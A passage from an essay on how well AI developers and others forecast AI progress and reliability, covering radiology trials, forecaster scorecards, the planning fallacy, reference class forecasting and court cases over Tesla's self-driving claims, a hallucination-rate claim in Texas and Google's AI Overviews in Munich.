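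Breast screening has produced much stronger evidence. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram. In a Stockholm study of 55,581 women, published in 2023, two radiologists found 250 cancers, AI alone found 246, and one radiologist with AI found 261. AI alone did about as well on this task as two specialists, but radiologists still discussed each suspicious case and made the final decision on whether to call the woman back.

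A larger Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system that used AI to choose whether one or two should read each scan. The AI system cut the number of readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers. Results published in early 2026 showed that it also led to slightly fewer cancers between screenings, at 1.55 per thousand women compared with 1.76 under the usual reading. This is good evidence that fewer doctors can read more scans safely, though at least one radiologist still read every scan.

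Some products work alone on easy cases. In 2022 Oxipit's ChestLink became the first allowed under European regulations to report on chest X-rays it classifies as entirely normal and pass the rest to a radiologist. In a Danish study published in 2023, ChestLink missed fewer than 1% of abnormal X-rays and could have cleared 120 of 1,529 patients, about 8%, without a doctor.

### More radiologists, better paid

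Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to the *New York Times*. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third in that time, so their pay rose by about a tenth after inflation.

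In a Vancouver study, radiologists spent about 36% of their time reading scans and the rest on work such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI took over all the reading and nothing else changed, the same staff could handle about 1.6 times as many patients (1 ÷ 0.64). Doctors could easily use much of that extra capacity, because they tend to order more scans when scans become quicker and cheaper.

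Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists to read most scans together.

His forecast did not come true within five years. It had partly come true by this autumn, when his ten-year limit ran out. AI had matched specialists at breast screening, but the trials don't show that it does better than specialists across the full range of scans. Technical problems caused part of the delay. Early programs failed on images from unfamiliar hospitals, and rare diseases are harder still because there are few examples to learn from. Institutions also slowed progress, because regulators approve tools for one narrow task at a time and hospitals need someone to take responsibility for a missed cancer.

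The advice to stop training radiologists was worse than the forecast. An American doctor needs about five years after medical school to qualify as a radiologist, so if hospitals had stopped training them in 2016, the supply of new ones would have run out around 2021, during a shortage.

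## Whether developers' forecasts are biased, and why

Dostert, Gates and Hinton all expected success too soon, and so did most of the people who set dates for driverless cars. But many of these forecasts are famous because they failed, so we can't conclude from them that people who work on a technology nearly always give dates that are too early.

Suppose company heads make 200 forecasts and half of them come true. Ten years later, people still quote 40 of the 100 failures and 5 of the 100 successes. Of the quoted forecasts, 40 out of 45 failed, or 89%, although the true failure rate is 50%. A list made up only of missed deadlines would give a failure rate of 100% whatever the true rate is. To measure the true rate, someone has to write down every forecast before its outcome is known.

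A forecast that something will happen by 2025 can be wrong only if that date is too early. If it happens in 2022, the forecast counts as correct, even though it was three years too cautious. So even a complete list of such forecasts would show errors in only one direction. Comparing stated probabilities with how often the events happened would be a fairer test of bias, but executives rarely give probabilities.

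### Two forecasters who grade themselves

Each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, and Benaich's team grades every one a year later. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, the team counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate was 48%, or 57% if partly right forecasts count as half.

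The State of AI Report team sometimes grades its own forecasts generously. Its *AI predictions for 2027* lists every verdict with a reason. In 2021 the team forecast that a much smaller model would match the best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test. The small model scored 89.53% against 90.88%, which the team called "almost matched" and counted as a hit. It also gave half credit to a forecast that regulators would investigate an AI media company over the 2024 US election, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time." Changing both to misses would lower the two rates only slightly, to 46% and 55%.

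Benaich's team thinks its misses were mostly errors of timing, not direction. In 22 of the 23 misses, something it expected had not happened within the year. The exception was investment in humanoid robots, which more than doubled when the team expected it to tail off. But most of the forecasts were that something would happen by a deadline, so nearly all the misses had to be events that hadn't happened in time. None of the 69 forecasts is about how often AI systems make mistakes, so the record provides little evidence about reliability. It does show that well-informed people who predicted fairly unlikely events within a year were right about half the time.

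Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions in 2018 and has graded them every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that he was "a little too optimistic", although he thinks many readers in 2018 found him very pessimistic.

Many of Brooks's predictions give a year before which something will not happen, so they are wrong only if it happens sooner. For example, he said electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so the prediction was right, but anyone who had read it as an estimate would have been badly misled. In mid-2026, Brooks graded seven predictions up to 18 months early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and six were of this kind.

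Brooks's forecast about driverless taxis is his hardest to defend. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks gives such cases a separate label, "hemming and hawing", because remote staff help Waymo's cars and he thinks the technology that companies promised still hasn't arrived. But by the same definition of driverless operation that Musk's forecasts had to meet, Brooks was too pessimistic by more than seven years.

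### Students and their deadlines

Psychologists have measured how people forecast their own work when they have nothing to sell. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. They also asked for one date if everything went as well as possible and another if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

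| Assumption | Average forecast | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The theses took 55.5 days on average, excluding four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Half the students took longer than even their worst-case forecasts. The forecasts were still useful, because students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between forecast and result. A forecaster can correctly predict which of two tasks will take longer and still give dates that are too early for both.

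In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues tried to correct the optimism. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment, due in one or two weeks. Reminding students how late they usually finished made little difference. When students also described how they might finish this assignment just as late, their average forecast was almost exactly right, whereas the forecasts of students who didn't do this exercise were 1.3 days too early on average. However, their individual forecasts still typically missed by about two days, because some students had become too pessimistic while others were as optimistic as before.

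Outsiders made the opposite mistake and overestimated. Other students predicted that the untreated group would take 8.5 days on average, while the group itself predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The outsiders were no more accurate than the group, which is a reason to be cautious about treating critics of AI companies as neutral.

The thesis study shows that people can give dates that are much too early without intending to deceive. But the size of the students' error can't be used to correct forecasts by company heads. A thesis is a familiar kind of task that one person controls, while Altman was forecasting what hundreds of researchers would achieve on a problem nobody had solved.

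*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes an experiment that gives better evidence about executives. Chief financial officers of large American companies gave a range for the next year's stock market return and were 80% sure it would contain the true figure. The true figure fell outside their ranges 67% of the time, rather than the 20% they expected. So senior executives can be badly overconfident about a subject they follow closely, although, unlike AI developers, they were not forecasting something they controlled or were selling.

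### Railways and the outside view

Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) reports average cost overruns of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Railways also attracted about half as many passengers as forecast. Flyvbjerg argues that bad data can't explain this. Honest mistakes would fall both above and below the actual figures and get smaller as methods improved, but the errors were mostly in one direction and had not shrunk in 70 years.

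His remedy is to ignore the details of the plan at first and look at how similar projects turned out. This is called reference class forecasting, and it has three steps:

1. Find a group of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to be relevant.
2. Work out how the results of those projects were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped write a school curriculum in Israel. His team expected it to take 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, was then asked how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

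This method is hard to apply to AI reliability because nobody agrees on which past projects to use for comparison. Driverless cars are an obvious candidate, but the best-known forecasts about them are a biased sample, and chatbots differ from cars in several ways that affect the timing. Flyvbjerg admits that the method is harder to use for new technologies and may miss outcomes without precedent. The method works better for a forecaster with a long record. Anyone judging Musk's forecast for self-driving in 2022 could have looked at his forecasts for 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2021.

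### A mistaken result about AI experts

Forecasts of human-level AI seem to offer a larger sample. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 of them in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* and reported that experts did no better than non-experts. Of the 62 predictions they labelled expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

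The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the researchers had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the data again for AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*:

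| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The samples are small, but the people trying to build human-level AI expected it soonest. They may have known more or been more hopeful. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The same must be true of company heads. Someone who thinks trustworthy AI is fifty years away is unlikely to start a company to sell it, and would struggle to find investors. Heads of AI companies could therefore be too optimistic as a group even if all of them are sincere.

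These predictions were about events decades away, so they are weak evidence of how well people forecast hallucination rates a year or two ahead. Forecasters with short deadlines can at least learn from the results, and Armstrong and Sotala list such feedback among the main conditions for good expert judgement.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best score at the time was about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%.

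In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. By March 2026, Cotra thought her January forecast of agents' time horizons was much too low.

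Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved, because it needed a new insight rather than a known amount of work. An AI-assisted proof arrived in November 2026.

So people don't always expect too much of AI too soon. But most of these cautious forecasts came from outsiders, while the early dates for reliability came from developers. The difference could come from what was being forecast or from who was forecasting. Buehler's outsiders were too pessimistic even about ordinary coursework, which suggests that who is forecasting may matter. A good test would be to ask the same people for both kinds of forecast on the same day.

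There is also a mathematical reason to expect capability before reliability. A famous problem needs to be solved only once. If a model has a chance *p* of solving it on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose a new model raises *p*, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 0.1% to 1%. The chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts then rises from 39% to 99%, which is a breakthrough for the laboratory. But a user who asks the new model once will still get a wrong answer 99% of the time, and will hardly notice any difference from the old model.

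Real attempts are not independent, so extra attempts help less than this. The laboratory also needs a way to recognise the one correct answer. Proof-checking software can do that in mathematics, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no comparable check. This helps explain why forecasters can underestimate the next record if they have watched typical performance, and why developers who have watched the records can expect people to stop checking the answers sooner than they will.

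### Knowledge, hope and money

Unlike outsiders, developers see new models months before release and know which methods are starting to work. Altman's forecast of the improvement in ordinary ChatGPT use was only two months off, if OpenAI's own tests are reliable. But developers can know how fast a system is improving without knowing how many problems are left.

A memo by California's Department of Motor Vehicles gives a rare inside view of one such forecast. In March 2021 its officials asked Tesla's staff about Musk's claim that the cars would drive themselves that year. The head of Tesla's Autopilot software answered that the claim did "not match engineering reality". The staff said Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement. So Tesla's engineers knew the public forecast was unrealistic, but Musk may still have believed it.

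Flyvbjerg thinks that deliberate exaggeration is common when a lot of money is at stake. He quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Kahneman had put more weight on honest optimism, but he came to agree with Flyvbjerg that both matter and that exaggeration matters more as the pressure rises. By that argument, the head of an AI company who needs to raise billions of dollars has a stronger motive to exaggerate than almost anyone.

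However, a motive to predict early dates doesn't prove that developers were insincere. An honest optimist and a cynical salesman would name the same early date, so we can't distinguish them by checking whether the forecast came true. We would need private forecasts, like the ones in the Tesla memo, or bets. Suleyman apparently didn't take up Marcus's offer, but that is weak evidence because a busy executive has other reasons to ignore a challenge on X. Flyvbjerg also mentions an experiment in which people who had been made to feel powerful underestimated the time a task would take more than others did. A chief executive might therefore be more optimistic than a student without being any less honest.

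I think optimism can explain most of the early dates, especially since optimists are the ones who start AI companies. Sales and fundraising probably better explain why people announce the dates so confidently. Musk's forecasts are the hardest to attribute to optimism alone, because he kept making them after earlier ones had failed. Even so, Buehler and colleagues found that students who finished late tended to blame temporary causes specific to that assignment, which would give them little reason to change their next forecast.

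The lack of a penalty for missed forecasts removes a reason to correct for optimism, though it doesn't cause the optimism. A chief executive who tells an interviewer when hallucination will end has no budget to overrun, but NASA did when it planned the Apollo programme in the 1960s. When its engineers estimated that Apollo would cost $10 billion, its managers objected that they had assumed everything would work. The engineers raised the figure to $13 billion, and the managers raised it again to $20 billion before going to Congress. Flyvbjerg credits this margin with keeping Apollo on budget.

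### What courts have punished

A 1995 US law makes it hard for shareholders to sue companies over forecasts. It protects companies' statements about the future if they come with proper warnings, or if the shareholders can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. In September 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a shareholders' suit over Tesla's self-driving statements, partly because some of the statements concerned future plans.

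Claims about the present carry more legal risk than forecasts. In August 2025 another federal judge in California let groups of Tesla owners sue together over Tesla's claim that their cars already had all the hardware needed to drive themselves. That December, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla changed its marketing and avoided the suspension.

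Texas has applied consumer law to a developer's claims about its hallucination rate. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patients' data. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<.001%", or "<1 per 100,000", according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). The Texas Attorney General announced in September 2024 that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals.

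The figure would have been very hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 100,000 has a severe error, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors (by the rule of three). At five minutes per summary, this would take a doctor 25,000 hours.

Pieces paid nothing but agreed to be accurate about how well its products work. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) describes further obligations but no fine. Healthcare Dive reported that the company denied wrongdoing and said it believed its error rate was correct, so the settlement doesn't establish the true rate. It does suggest an incentive to make forecasts rather than claims about current performance, because a company may have to defend a claim that its error rate is below 0.001%, but probably not a prediction that the rate will be below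 0.001% next year.

A company can also be liable for an error without having promised anything. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in 2019. The driver was using Autopilot and had looked away to pick up his phone. The jury put most of the blame on him and a third on Tesla.

A court in Munich applied similar reasoning to text on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had described two publishers as involved in scams and subscription traps. The model had apparently confused them with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection. The court banned Google from repeating most of the claims, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The maximum fine is €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host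 privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. According to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the judges treated the summaries differently because Google's system had written new statements instead of listing existing ones, and only Google controlled how it worked. The judges also thought people could use the internet perfectly well without the summaries, so Google couldn't claim the protection that courts give search engines for being indispensable.

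Google argued that users could check the links in its AI summaries and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a false statement doesn't become lawful because readers could look it up, and that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone regarded them as unreliable. Checking the links may not help much. The Decoder cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi in which the summaries were right 91% of the time, but the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct answers.

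The Munich decision is a temporary injunction, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under other German laws, and the Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. If that court agrees, saying that AI makes mistakes will be a poor defence for companies sued in Germany over their AI's errors.
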